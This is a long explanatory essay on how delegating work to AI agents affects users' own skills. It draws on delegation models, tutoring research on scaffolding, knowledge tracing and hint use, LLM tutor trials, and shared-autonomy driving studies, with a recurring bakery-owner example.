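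The bakery owner's skill-building agent teaches her and also has her fill in the whole forecast by hand in two months of the year. With only those two months of practice, her long-run skill at D = 2 would be 0.09. If she also learned from the agent's work in the other ten months, it would be about 0.61 at b = 4 and about 0.34 at b = 1. On these assumptions, the agent's explanations raise her skill far more than the two months of practice do, though the model cannot represent how practice affects her ability to learn from explanations.

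It may also be wrong to treat b as fixed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm deciding how much to involve a worker who is less skilled than its AI. In that model, the worker's learning depends on the AI sometimes working, which gives her something to learn from, and sometimes failing, which gives her practice at doing without it. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has to involve the worker more just to maintain her skill.

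### Interventions that change the habit

Huang and Vishnoi test three changes to how people decide to delegate. Each keeps the skill equation the same but moves the dividing line.

The mildest option is to have people react more strongly to evidence against the AI, for example by cutting back on AI use twice as fast when their own work turns out better. This enlarges the high-skill region, but it only takes effect once a person outperforms the AI. It doesn't help a beginner who hasn't reached that point, because the equations describing her progress are the same as before.

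A more useful change is to add a penalty for delegating, so that people take the long-run value of their skill into account. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that the penalty could come from self-control, from a training objective that rewards practice, or from friction that an institution adds. An agent that asks for its owner's estimate before showing its own adds this kind of friction. In the delegation equation, the penalty has the same effect as more AI errors, although the AI's work doesn't get worse. An AI with a skill of 0.9 has an error of 0.01, and a penalty of 0.08 raises that to 0.09, the same as for an AI with a skill of 0.7. A person whose own skill is 0.7 could then delegate up to 18% of her tasks without sliding towards low skill, compared with at most 5% without the penalty.

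The last is a penalty for AI-generated work that a teacher detects, which raises the error from (1 − a)² to 1 − a. For an AI with a skill of 0.9, that is an increase from 0.01 to 0.1. The teacher would have to catch about 89% of AI-written work to match the effect of the 0.08 cost. Even if the penalty makes sense for homework, it doesn't carry over to personal agents, because users are entitled to use their own agents.

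### Do other models agree?

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) start from different assumptions in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* and find the same kind of split. In their model, people copy peers who are doing better, and AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI because everyone's output starts to look alike. Skill decay produces two stable outcomes only when its effect is stronger than this loss of originality.

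Their model also gives more reason for optimism about teaching. It includes a floor, the skill that people keep even if they always use AI. In the simplified version, with their example values, the split disappears once that floor exceeds roughly 73% of an expert's skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, the low-skill outcome persists however much people learn from the AI, as long as there is some decay.

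Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies whether a population that relies on AI can go back. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, experts adopt AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With the paper's default settings, however, people who rely on AI stop using it only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. Someone who gives up AI starts with little skill and does worse than her peers until she relearns it, so she is likely to switch back. Temporarily low AI prices can therefore leave people dependent on AI after prices rise again. The threshold for returning depends on how quickly people relearn a skill, not on how quickly they lose it, which is a reason for an agent to keep its user able to relearn quickly.

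In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that if the accuracy of AI advice passes a certain threshold and people readily cut back their own effort, society's shared general knowledge eventually disappears, even though each person still gets good advice.

### How much the numbers are worth

Huang and Vishnoi use the values D = 2 and k = 3 as illustrations and don't claim that their model is calibrated to real people. To show how a researcher could estimate these values, they work through four rounds of 50 tasks using made-up data. A real study would need to record how much each person delegates and give each person randomly chosen tasks to do without AI, because the tasks that people choose to do alone may not be typical. Finding that early delegation had no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled would count against the model,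 as would finding that a better AI didn't lower the level of delegation at which people start to lose skill.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do use real data in a similar model. They estimate how fast people forget in four fields, including about 0.02 a week for colonoscopy and 0.002 a month for airline pilots. Per month, the doctors' rate is roughly 40 times the pilots'. But each estimate comes from a single reported decline, so it can't show whether the equation is right. The pilots' figure also treats 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of ability.

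In Park and colleagues' simulations, people's average capability stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80, but drops to 0.16 when the AI's capability reaches 0.90. If people do one task in five without AI, their average capability rises to 0.31. They stress that this is a 92% improvement, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. They also acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse, which follows from the form of their equations.

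Their one estimate of both learning and forgetting comes from school mathematics scores in 15 countries, with internet use as a proxy for delegation. In that estimate, forgetting is about a third as fast as learning, while Huang and Vishnoi's D = 2 makes it twice as fast. The equations differ and many other things affect school results, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a long-run skill of 0.54 is not a forecast for a person who delegates 30% of her work.

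The fall to zero is also partly a simplification. In the general version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill decays to a default level, which could stand for what an educated adult can do without special practice. If that level is 0.3, the trap remains but is less deep, and the saddle point for an AI with a skill of 0.9 moves from 5% delegation to about 8%.

A more serious weakness is that the model includes how many tasks people delegate but not how they use the AI on each one. In the logic-puzzle data from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, skill was more closely associated with how much independent reasoning people kept doing than with how often they asked for help. The experiments with fractions and Trio also suggest this. Two people who delegate equally could therefore end up with quite different skills. Huang and Vishnoi list checking and repairing the AI's work as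 something still to be modelled.

### When the AI is better than any person

The claim about long-run results also depends on the model's assumption that a person who practises without AI keeps improving until she reaches the best possible performance. Under this assumption, she eventually overtakes any AI whose skill is below that level. But real people level off, and in some tasks they do so before matching the AI.

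Suppose the bakery owner's skill at predicting late payments can never exceed 0.8, and the agent's skill is 0.9. In the long run she delegates every forecast and gets better results than she ever could alone. Before that, her results can be worse than her unassisted best for a while, because her skill may slip while she still does much of the work herself. She permanently loses her unassisted skill. The high-skill outcome disappears because the agent's work always looks better than hers, so she keeps delegating more. A penalty on delegation could bring that outcome back, but it would have to exceed 0.03, the difference between her lowest possible error (0.04) and the agent's (0.01). She would have to value keeping the skill more than avoiding 0.03 of extra error on every forecast she makes herself.

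## What does tutoring research say about giving help and withdrawing it?

Huang and Vishnoi's model includes a number, b, for how quickly a person learns from the AI's work, but doesn't explain what makes b large or small. Tutoring researchers have worked on that problem for about fifty years and found that people learn more when a tutor gives just enough help to keep them making progress and withdraws it as they improve. Good tutoring software raises test scores by a moderate amount. Results for tutors built on language models are mixed so far. Pupils who can get answers on request tend to end up worse off, while hints usually prevent that loss but don't always produce a gain.

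### Scaffolding and fading

Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976), in *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, studied a tutor who helped young children build a wooden pyramid. They used "scaffolding" to mean help that lets a novice finish a task he couldn't finish alone. According to Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, such a tutor gives the child fewer choices, points out the features that matter and sometimes demonstrates a better solution.

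A similar puzzle study from the year before, by Wood and Middleton, compared tutors with one another. VanLehn et al. (2007) report that children in the study learned most from tutors who gave them only enough information to take the next step. Three of the tutors instead showed the child how to put everything together and then asked the child to do the same, an approach that Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". An agent that hands over a finished forecast with a clear explanation does much the same. Three tutors teaching children a puzzle are weak evidence about adults managing their accounts, but the result suggests that a good explanation may not be enough for people to learn.

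People often discuss scaffolding together with the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the distance between what a child can solve alone and what she can solve with guidance. Two children who score the same alone may score very differently with help, and Vygotsky thought the score with help was the better guide to what to teach next. The American psychologist Ann Brown and her colleagues turned this into a test, giving a child one hint after another and counting how many she needed. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, educators merged Vygotsky's zone with scaffolding only after the 1976 study, and few questioned the foundations of the combined idea.

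By Vygotsky's idea, what the bakery owner can do with help shows what she is ready to learn, not what she has already learned. If she can work out the effect of a late payment after two hints, that is a good thing to teach her now. If she needs the agent to fill in the whole line, she probably has to learn something simpler first.

Pea makes fading part of the definition of scaffolding. The tutor keeps adjusting the help to what the learner can do, and gives less as the learner improves. If the support is never withdrawn, Pea calls it "distributed intelligence", meaning that a person and a tool accomplish something together and nobody expects the person to manage without the tool. Airline passengers, for example, aren't expected to learn to fly the plane. Reviewing educational software in 2004, he was struck that its designers reported no evidence about fading. He compared their students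 to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner. A student might similarly fill in every box of a science program correctly without understanding the science.

### How much help, and for whom

A tutor has to choose how much to explain, since too much help leaves the learner nothing to work out and too little leaves her stuck. Koedinger and Aleven (2007) called this choice the assistance dilemma in *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors*. Their tutors were programs that follow a student through each step of a problem. Giving information saves time and prevents pointless mistakes, but withholding it makes the learner produce the answer herself, which is often how she learns it. The right amount of help varies from learner to learner.

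Teachers commonly change the amount of help over time by fading worked examples, which are problems with their full solutions written out. For the bakery owner, the first might show her balance at the end of each week if the cafés pay two weeks late: £5,000, £4,500, £1,000 overdrawn, then £4,500. The next has the cafés paying one week late and leaves the last balance for her to fill in. The one after that leaves the last two, and so on until she completes the table herself. At each stage she sees how the early steps lead to the ones she has to do.

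Worked examples suit beginners, but as people learn more, full solutions help them less and eventually slow them down. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that a beginner has to keep too many new things in mind at once, and a written solution reduces that load. Someone who already knows the method wastes attention reading the solution and reconciling it with what she knows. *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain blog post, adds a motivational explanation, that help can make a novice feel more competent, while an expert may feel that it takes away her independence. The post draws on a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, who pooled 60 studies with almost 6,000 people and found the reversal on average.

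The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* uses "expertise" to mean knowledge of a specific task, not professional standing. So an agent shouldn't treat the bakery owner as a novice or an expert in general. She may predict Saturday's takings better than software can but not know when her tax bill is due.

The dilemma looks different when learners are making something that matters to them. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) asked 20 graduate students in computing to write maths problems and then revise them with help from GPT-4o. In one session the model gave each student two guiding questions about their problem, and in the other it gave two rewritten versions. Revision took longer with the questions, and the problems improved more with the rewritten versions, mainly in clarity and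 novelty. Some of that improvement may have come from the model's wording, which students could copy into the problems that raters scored. The pilot didn't test what students could do afterwards without help, so it doesn't show what they learned from the questions.

### How a tutoring program decides that help can stop

Tutoring software needs a rule for deciding that a student has learned something. The best-known one is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson (1994) described in *Knowledge Tracing*. For each skill, the program keeps an estimate of the probability that the student knows it, and updates the estimate every time she attempts a step that needs the skill. It uses four numbers:

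- the prior, the probability that she knew the skill before starting, say 0.3
- the slip rate, the probability that she gets a step wrong although she knows the skill, say 0.1
- the guess rate, the probability that she gets it right without knowing the skill, say 0.2
- the learning rate, the probability that she learns the skill at each attempt if she didn't know it, say 0.1

After a correct answer, the program first asks how likely it is that someone who answered correctly knows the skill. If p is the old estimate, the answer is

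p × (1 − slip) / [p × (1 − slip) + (1 − p) × guess]

With p = 0.3, this is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66. The program then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.34 for the chance that she learned the skill on this step, which brings the estimate to 0.69. The table shows what happens if she gets three steps right in a row.

| Correct step | Estimate before | After the correct answer | After allowing for learning |
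|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Programs usually set the mark for mastery at 0.95, so she passes after the third step and the program moves on. If she had got the second step wrong, the estimate would have dropped from 0.69 back to 0.30, and she would have needed three more correct steps to pass.

The formula also shows why correct answers given with AI help are useless as evidence of skill. Suppose the owner can ask her agent for the answer, so that even without the skill she gets 90% of steps right. The guess rate is then 0.9, the same as her chance of being right if she has the skill. A correct answer therefore leaves the estimate at 0.30, and only the allowance for learning raises it, to 0.37. After 26 copied answers the estimate would pass the mastery mark, only because the program assumes that people learn a little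 on every attempt. Tutoring programs avoid this by scoring only the student's first attempt at each step and counting a request for a hint as a mistake. A hint on the first step would lower the estimate from 0.30 to 0.15.

The standard version of knowledge tracing assumes that people never forget. A student who passes the mark probably knows the skill now but may not know it next month. To get evidence of learning in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense, a program would have to test her again after a gap.

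### How large are the gains?

Researchers usually report gains from tutoring in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of one standard deviation would move an average pupil above 84% of the comparison group.

The most famous figure is from Benjamin Bloom's *The 2 Sigma Problem* (1984), which reported that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations above the average in an ordinary class, or higher than 98% of that class. The figure comes from two doctoral students' experiments, which lasted about three weeks and covered topics new to the pupils. Tutored pupils had to score 90% on a quiz before moving on. Pupils in another class that used quizzes the same way, but required only 80%, scored about one standard deviation above the ordinary class. So a good part of the tutoring effect came from making pupils master each unit,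 and the higher quiz requirement probably accounts for some of the rest.

Later reviews found much smaller gains. Kurt VanLehn reviewed tutoring experiments in *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems* (2011). Kulik and Fletcher pooled 50 evaluations of tutoring software in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016).

| Review and type of tutoring | Gain in standard deviations | Where an average pupil would end up |
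|---|---|---|
| Bloom, human tutor with a 90% mark | 2.0 | 98th percentile |
| VanLehn, human tutor | 0.79 | 79th |
| VanLehn, software that responds to each step | 0.76 | 78th |
| VanLehn, software that responds only to the final answer | 0.31 | 62nd |
| Kulik and Fletcher, all evaluations (median) | 0.66 | 75th |
| Kulik and Fletcher, standardized tests only | 0.13 | 55th |

In VanLehn's review, tutoring programs that responded to each step helped about as much as human tutors did, while programs that waited for the final answer helped less than half as much. This suggests that a personal agent should comment on each step of the bakery owner's forecast as the owner works on it, instead of waiting until it is finished.

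The last row is less encouraging. Kulik and Fletcher found large gains on tests that researchers or teachers wrote to match what the software taught, but small gains on standardized tests. Pupils learned what they practised, and little of it carried over to a broader test. This is a serious limitation for schools. It may matter less to a bakery owner who wants to forecast her own cash flow, though she would still need her skill to carry over when a new loan changes the forecast.

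### Students who click through the hints

Tutoring programs usually offer a series of hints, from a vague pointer to a final hint that gives the answer. Many students quickly discover that they can click through to the answer and type it in. *Detecting Student Misuse of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Baker, Corbett and Koedinger, 2004) found that students who often exploited the program's hints and feedback to get right answers learned only about two thirds as much as similar students who didn't. The researchers didn't assign anyone to click through hints, so some of the difference may reflect motivation.

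Removing the final hint isn't a good solution, because some students really are stuck. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) review attempts to build AI tutors that withhold answers altogether. Pupils with an agent that only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to work. Another tutor that taught by questioning was rated less helpful than direct help, and its students learned no more. When 885 students could turn off a tutor's restrictions, half of them did.

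That last figure matters most for a personal agent. A school can give pupils only the restricted tutor, although they may use another chatbot at home. The bakery owner can change her agent's settings or switch to one that doesn't ask her anything.

### Trials of tutors built on language models

Language models make it easier to test the old choice between giving and withholding help in tutoring, because researchers can give two groups the same model with different instructions. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports such a test in the Turkish high-school trial mentioned earlier, which had nearly 1,000 pupils. Pupils practised maths with an open chatbot similar to ChatGPT, a guided tutor, or only their usual books and notes. The guided tutor gave hints that teachers had helped to write and was instructed not to give away the answer. Everyone then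 took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score, compared with pupils without AI | Exam score, compared with pupils without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The guided tutor prevented the harm. It more than doubled pupils' practice scores but did not improve their exam results, so pupils lost most of the gain when they no longer had the tutor.

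A trial at Harvard had much better results. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025), 194 students in a physics course each learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in a class where students solved problems together. The tutor had carefully written instructions, which included full solutions and told it to take students through one step at a time. Students' median learning gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and they typically finished sooner.

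The two trials tested different uses of a tutor. At Harvard, the tutor replaced a class, so students without it had to learn the topic another way, at the group's pace. In Turkey, a teacher went over the material before anyone practised, so the tutor had less to add. The Harvard students also took their test straight after the lesson, so their scores are weak evidence of what they knew a month later. A personal agent is usually closer to the Turkish case, because its user is trying to finish work rather than learn a topic.

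Other trials had results closer to Bastani's than Kestin's. Hou and colleagues describe a programming study similar to their own, in which students using either an unrestricted assistant or a tutor that couldn't write code scored higher on the task than students without AI, but gained no more knowledge. In the two-year school trial mentioned earlier, a coaching tutor did no better than ordinary practice software.

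Step-by-step help can also affect strong and weak students differently. In *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2026), Myung, Jin and colleagues gave 157 eighth-graders in South Korea a chat-based English writing tool for six weeks. Their teacher had asked for a tool that gave hints in stages and made students try first. Students got better at writing grammatical sentences. But stronger students mostly used the tool for small tasks such as translating a word, while weaker ones asked for whole sentences, came to depend on it more and lost motivation. The teacher also found it harder to notice who was struggling, because the tool had raised everyone's work to a decent level.

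Myung and colleagues based their comparison of strong and weak pupils on the conversations of 15 pupils, and one researcher watched three lessons. This is careful observation, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. The finding fits the expertise reversal effect in an unwelcome way. The pupils who most needed support got it as a string of small steps under time pressure, and each step uses up lesson time for a pupil who can't yet write the sentence.

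### A tutor that raises and lowers its help

Most of these tutors follow a fixed policy of giving answers, giving hints, or only asking questions. Hou and colleagues built one that gives more help when the learner is stuck and less as soon as she uses it. They tested it against two simpler tutors with 131 adults, who each wrote three short Python programs, such as a bus-fare calculator, using a different tutor for each. The answering tutor explained and wrote code whenever someone asked. The questioning tutor only asked questions until the learner said she was giving up or had been through a set number of rounds. All three ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

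The adaptive tutor divides each task into decisions that the program depends on. In the bus-fare task, for example, the learner has to decide whether 9:00 exactly counts as peak time. If she asks for help with a decision, or asks the tutor to write the code before she has made it, the tutor goes through these steps:

1. It names the decision and points to where the answer can be found.
2. It asks again with a specific hint.
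3. It works through a smaller problem of the same kind and asks her to apply the idea.
4. It makes the decision for her, explains why and continues.

If a student uses the help at any stage, the tutor starts again from the first step the next time she gets stuck. If it reaches the fourth step, it tells her only that decision and keeps asking about the others. Questions it can simply answer, such as how to write a line of Python, don't count towards the four steps. The steps make people who want the answer think before they get it, and give people who are really stuck a way out. Hou and colleagues wrote the steps by hand, whereas other researchers train a model to teach by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards.

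| Per session, on average | Answering tutor | Questioning tutor | Adaptive tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort that learners reported (1–5) | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.44 |
| Frustration that learners reported (1–5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Messages from the learner | 5.0 | 14.0 | 16.8 |
| Sessions in which the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51% | 24% | 50% |
| Sessions in which the tutor put its own work into the learner's workspace | 24% | 9% | 48% |
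| Complete programs that the tutor wrote in the chat | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.89 |

People who used the adaptive tutor reported about as much effort as those who used the questioning tutor. They reported less frustration than that group, but more than people whose tutor just answered. They asked their tutor to build things as often as users of the answering tutor did, and it did more of the work. Hou and colleagues conclude that the amount of work a tutor does is separate from the amount of thinking it requires of the user. A tutor can do a great deal for someone and still leave them the decisions. This is the study's most useful idea for personal agents, which nobody would use if they didn't do most of the work.

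Hou and colleagues report that the adaptive tutor "surrendered the full answer" in 6% of sessions, against 16% for the questioning tutor and 60% for the answering tutor. For the adaptive tutor, though, they counted only sessions in which a learner gave up or ran out of rounds. It wrote as many complete programs in the chat as the answering tutor did, but it first asked about the decisions in the program. The 6% therefore measures how often it gave the answer without doing so, not how often people left with a finished program.

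The study also can't show that anyone learned more. Nobody took a test without the tutor, and everyone analysed had passed all three tasks. The results leave out 31 of the 162 people who started, most of them because they completed no task. If frustration drove some of them away, the figures above understate frustration. The adaptive tutor's users reported a better understanding of their solution than the questioning tutor's users did, but people are often wrong about what they have learned.

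Hou and colleagues also studied how a tutor can tell that a learner has used a hint. In the theory, the tutor can reduce its help once the learner answers its question correctly. In practice, the adaptive tutor reduced its help 515 times, and only 282 of those reductions followed an answer to its question. In most of the other cases, the learner had pasted in a corrected plan or program without replying. Others wrote "it's fine" or something about a different part of the task.

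The researchers judged whether the tutor had been right to ease off by checking whether it later had to make the open decisions for the learner. It had to make 30% of them after a learner explained her reasoning, 26% after she pasted in work, and 20% after she said that things were fine, but 65% after she wrote about a different decision. The researchers conclude that a tutor should consider whether a reply addresses the decision in question, not how long or detailed it is.

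The 65% rests on only 20 open decisions. Across all replies that missed the point, the difference was about 11 percentage points, with a range of uncertainty from 2 to 22. The low figure for people who said things were fine may also mean that they stopped asking for help without understanding. The rule is still sensible for deciding whether to repeat a hint within a task. To decide that she no longer needs help on this kind of task, the tutor would need to see correct answers without hints, which is the evidence that knowledge tracing uses.

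### What carries over to someone with a deadline

Several of these findings should hold for working adults. An agent should judge its user's skill separately for each part of a job, because people need more help with some parts than others. It should ask a guiding question first, give a more specific hint if the question doesn't work, and eventually give the answer. When it estimates what the user can do alone, it should ignore anything they got right with its help.

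The goal of fading carries over less well. Pea questioned the need for it with tools that people can count on having, and thought that insisting on it might be "somewhat Puritanical" for modern times. He proposed weighing the risk of losing the tool against the effort of learning to do without it. By that test, the bakery owner has little reason to practise adding up wages. But Pea was writing about tools that people operate themselves, such as calculators and scientific software. An agent acts on its own estimates, so the owner still has to be able to check the café line.

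Mistakes also do more harm at work. A pupil's wrong answer is harmless, and she sometimes learns from correcting it. If the owner wrongly assumes that the cafés will pay on time, and the agent lets the forecast stand as a lesson, she may end up overdrawn. The agent has to correct the forecast before she uses it, which means helping earlier than a tutor would. Deadlines are another reason to help sooner. Sharmin's graduate students took longer with questions than with ready-made suggestions, and someone with a bank meeting at two o'clock may not be able to spare the extra minutes, however much she would learn from the questions.

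The estimate of mastery is the hardest part to carry over to a personal agent. In a maths program, a pupil may attempt dozens of steps in an evening, and the program knows the right answer to each. The owner predicts the cafés' payments once a month, and nobody knows whether she was right until the money arrives. Even then, the result may not reflect her skill, since a café owner's illness can make a good prediction wrong and a careless one may turn out right.

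Suppose, for illustration, that this uncertainty raises the slip rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.4. She would then need six correct predictions in a row, instead of three, to pass the mastery mark. That would take half a year, and someone who has the skill would get all six right only about 12% of the time. The agent could get its evidence sooner by asking her to make six predictions in an afternoon from records of past months, for which it already knows when the cafés paid. This would amount to a lesson, and she would have to be willing to sit through it.

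## How can an agent teach while it does the task?

The bakery owner got an agent to save time, so most of its teaching has to happen while they work on the monthly forecast rather than in separate lessons. Engineers first worked on this problem for machines that share control with a person, such as a car that helps its driver steer. Their most developed method guides people towards situations they can learn from and gives them less help there. Agents that write, code or plan can use simpler techniques, such as asking users to try first. Most of the evidence for those techniques is indirect, and the learning modes in current chatbots use only some of them.

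### Letting people make small mistakes

Bragg and Brunskill (2020) pointed out in *Fake It Till You Make It* that developers were making assistants adapt to people without considering whether the people learned anything. They used the term "learning-compatible performance support" for help that improves someone's results now and also teaches the task or maintains a skill.

The Stochastic Q Bumpers algorithm lets small mistakes happen and blocks many of the large ones. At each moment, it estimates a Q-value for every available action, which is the total reward a person can expect if she takes that action now and everything goes as well as possible afterwards. It then compares the value of her action with the value of the best one. If the gap is below a set threshold, she keeps control. Above the threshold, the algorithm may take over, and it is more likely to do so when the gap is larger.

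Suppose a student pilot's best move is worth 100 points and the threshold is a loss of 10. The algorithm allows a slightly clumsy turn worth 95, and she feels the aircraft drift. It will probably block a move worth 30, which would start a dive. Bragg and Brunskill report that the algorithm greatly improved learning in several tasks, including a complex flight-control task, while giving a high level of support.

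The method needs accurate Q-values, which are easy to get in a game but hard to get almost anywhere else. It also assumes that students learn the way a common kind of reinforcement-learning program does. A later proposal, *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (2025), works more like a driving instructor. It describes a car that works out which skills a driver has mastered, such as steering, and then helps her learn harder manoeuvres.

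### Steering people towards what they can learn

Several of the same researchers later developed *Proximal State Nudging*, which needs neither Q-values nor a theory of how people learn. In the driving version, the car blends its own steering, throttle and brakes with the driver's. At a help level of 0.8, the car's inputs get 80% of the weight and the driver's get 20%.

The method starts by estimating how much a person could learn from each situation, or "state". For a racing driver, a state includes where the car is on the track, which way it points and how fast it is going. The estimate is

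learnability = expected result with help − expected result without help

The program then scales this to a number between 0 and 1. Learnability is low if the driver can already handle a corner, because help adds nothing, and also if the corner is so hard that she would fail even with help. It is highest where she fails alone but succeeds with help, which is how the researchers express Vygotsky's zone of proximal development as a formula.

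Next, the program looks a few moves ahead along several possible paths and scores each one:

score = 0.5 × average learnability along the path + 0.5 × task result

Suppose the fastest path has a task result of 0.9 and an average learnability of 0.2, while a wider path has 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the fastest path scores 0.55 and the wider one 0.65, so the car nudges the driver towards the wider path. It makes the first move, then plans again.

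Finally, the program cuts its help where there is most to learn:

help level used = usual help level × (1 − learnability)

With a usual level of 0.8, the help level falls to 0.2 in a state with a learnability of 0.75, but only to 0.72 in a state with a learnability of 0.1. Help is reduced more in learnable states because people learn from the results of their own actions. If the car quietly corrects a bad turn, the driver may conclude that she steered well. Similarly, if the agent changed a wrong payment date without telling the bakery owner, she could see a good forecast and think her date had been right.

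Srivastava and colleagues first tested the method on simulated students in *Lunar Lander*, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. After 300 attempts, students trained with the method landed better on their own than students trained with the other kinds of help or with none. They also crashed much less during training than students who had no help.

The two tests on people used a driving simulator. Each had 30 participants, mostly university students, in three groups of ten. One group practised with *Proximal State Nudging*, another with ordinary shared control at a fixed help level of 0.8, and the third alone. Everyone drove without help before and after practising, so the researchers could measure their improvement.

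| | Racing: 2 practice laps | Parallel parking: 4 practice attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, compared with ordinary shared control | About 5 times the improvement in lap time | Over 7 times the improvement when starting from an unfamiliar angle |
| Learning, compared with practising alone | Smoother and closer to an expert's driving, but less improvement in lap time | More improvement, clear mainly from unfamiliar angles |
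| Collisions during practice | Fewer than half as many as practising alone | Fewer than 60% as many as practising alone, but more than with ordinary shared control |

These results are encouraging because the method gave people much of the safety of shared control and still let them learn. They are also preliminary, since each group had only ten people and the final test came within the same hour as the practice. The seven-to-one ratio could also reflect a modest gain if the other group hardly improved. Srivastava and colleagues say that longer studies should test whether people retain what they learned.

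The lap times complicate the result further, because people in the racing study were told to drive as fast as they could, and those who practised alone improved their times the most. The researchers suggest that these drivers neglected smooth control for speed. That may be true, but someone who only wants a faster lap and doesn't mind crashing in a simulator should probably practise alone. The case for nudging depends on mistakes doing serious harm, as they can on a real track or in a real bank account.

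People also used a simpler version than the one in the formula. In the game, the program updated its learnability estimates as each student improved. In the driving studies, it used fixed estimates based on earlier novices' driving, including 272 parking attempts by 17 drivers. For parking, the researchers also gave every path the same task result, so the car chose where to guide people by learnability alone. The experiments therefore show that steering people towards situations that are usually instructive for beginners helps, but not that a program can follow one person's progress and adjust.

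### What goes wrong when the helper is too good

The learnability formula relies on the helper sometimes failing. In *Lunar Lander*, for example, states far off to one side have low learnability because the student does badly there with or without help. An agent that can make any forecast has no such states. If it gets the best possible result M every time, the formula becomes

learnability = M − expected result without help

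M is the same everywhere, so the ranking depends only on how badly the person does alone. The formula still rules out what is too easy for her, but no longer what is too hard. This is an inference from the formula that the driving studies didn't test. In those studies, the driver's own inputs always affected the outcome, so even the assisted results weren't perfect.

The table uses made-up figures to illustrate the problem for three parts of the bakery owner's accounts. It gives the chance that the answer is right when she works alone, when she gets one hint, and when a perfect agent does the work.

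| Part of the accounts | Alone | After one hint | Agent does it | Gain from hint | Gain from agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next week's wages | 95% | 97% | 100% | 2 points | 5 points |
| When the cafés will pay | 55% | 85% | 100% | 30 points | 45 points |
| Size of next year's tax bill | 10% | 20% | 100% | 10 points | 90 points |

If the agent measures learnability by what it could do itself, it will pick the tax bill, which she can't work out without knowing a lot of accounting. Because the formula reduces help most where learnability is highest, the agent will then cut its help from 0.8 to 0.08 on the task she understands least.

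The last two columns suggest fixing this by comparing her unaided answer with her answer after a small, fixed amount of help. A hint helps only someone who nearly understands, so the café payments rank first. Brown's test, which counted the hints a child needed, used the same idea. Like the original formula, the gain from a hint is only a stand-in for learning, because it measures how much better her answer is now, not what she will remember next month.

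### Techniques for agents that write, code and plan

A car can adjust how much it helps by changing how hard it turns the wheel, but an agent that produces a document or a program has to choose which parts to leave to the user and what to tell her about the rest. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a coding assistant could vary its help by completing a word, a line or a whole function.

An agent can also teach by steering a conversation. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) describes Vantage, a platform on which a student solves a task with AI teammates. A single language model writes all the teammates' lines and steers the discussion towards moments when the student has to use the skill she is practising. Vantage uses invented tasks, whereas a personal agent has to find such moments in the user's own work.

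The simplest technique is to ask the user for an attempt first. *FaciliTrain* (2026) does this for people learning to lead group discussions. The learner hears a simulated discussion, responds aloud and gets feedback, and can retry up to three times before the program plays an expert's response. After five of these lessons, she handles a new discussion without support. An agent can do much the same with one question, as when the bakery owner's agent asks for her payment date before showing its own.

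*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect this to work. Participants solved a puzzle from the board game Connect Four or Othello with an AI assistant, then solved similar puzzles alone. The assistant, GPT-5.5, could always supply the best next move and gave it to anyone who asked, so people had access to nearly the same quality of help but used it differently.

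People who explained their thinking to the assistant tended to do better alone afterwards (a rank correlation of +0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), while people who asked directly for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). People also tended to do better alone when the assistant had explained the current position (+0.23) and worse when it had supplied the next move (−0.24).

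These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in people's rankings. Nobody assigned people to think aloud, so better players may simply have had more thoughts to share. Li and colleagues excluded self-described skilled players and had everyone make one move before the assistant was available, but a single move is a weak measure of ability. They also admitted only people who did well on a test of writing instructions for an AI, so beginners may behave differently. Still, the results agree with older research, which found that students who ask for just enough help to continue learn more than those who ask someone to finish the step.

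The agent can also do most of the job and leave one step for the user, an idea borrowed from faded worked examples. This suits an agent because the user still saves nearly as much time. The step should involve a decision that the user will have to make or check again, since typing alone teaches little, as Shen and Tamkin found with developers who retyped the AI's code.

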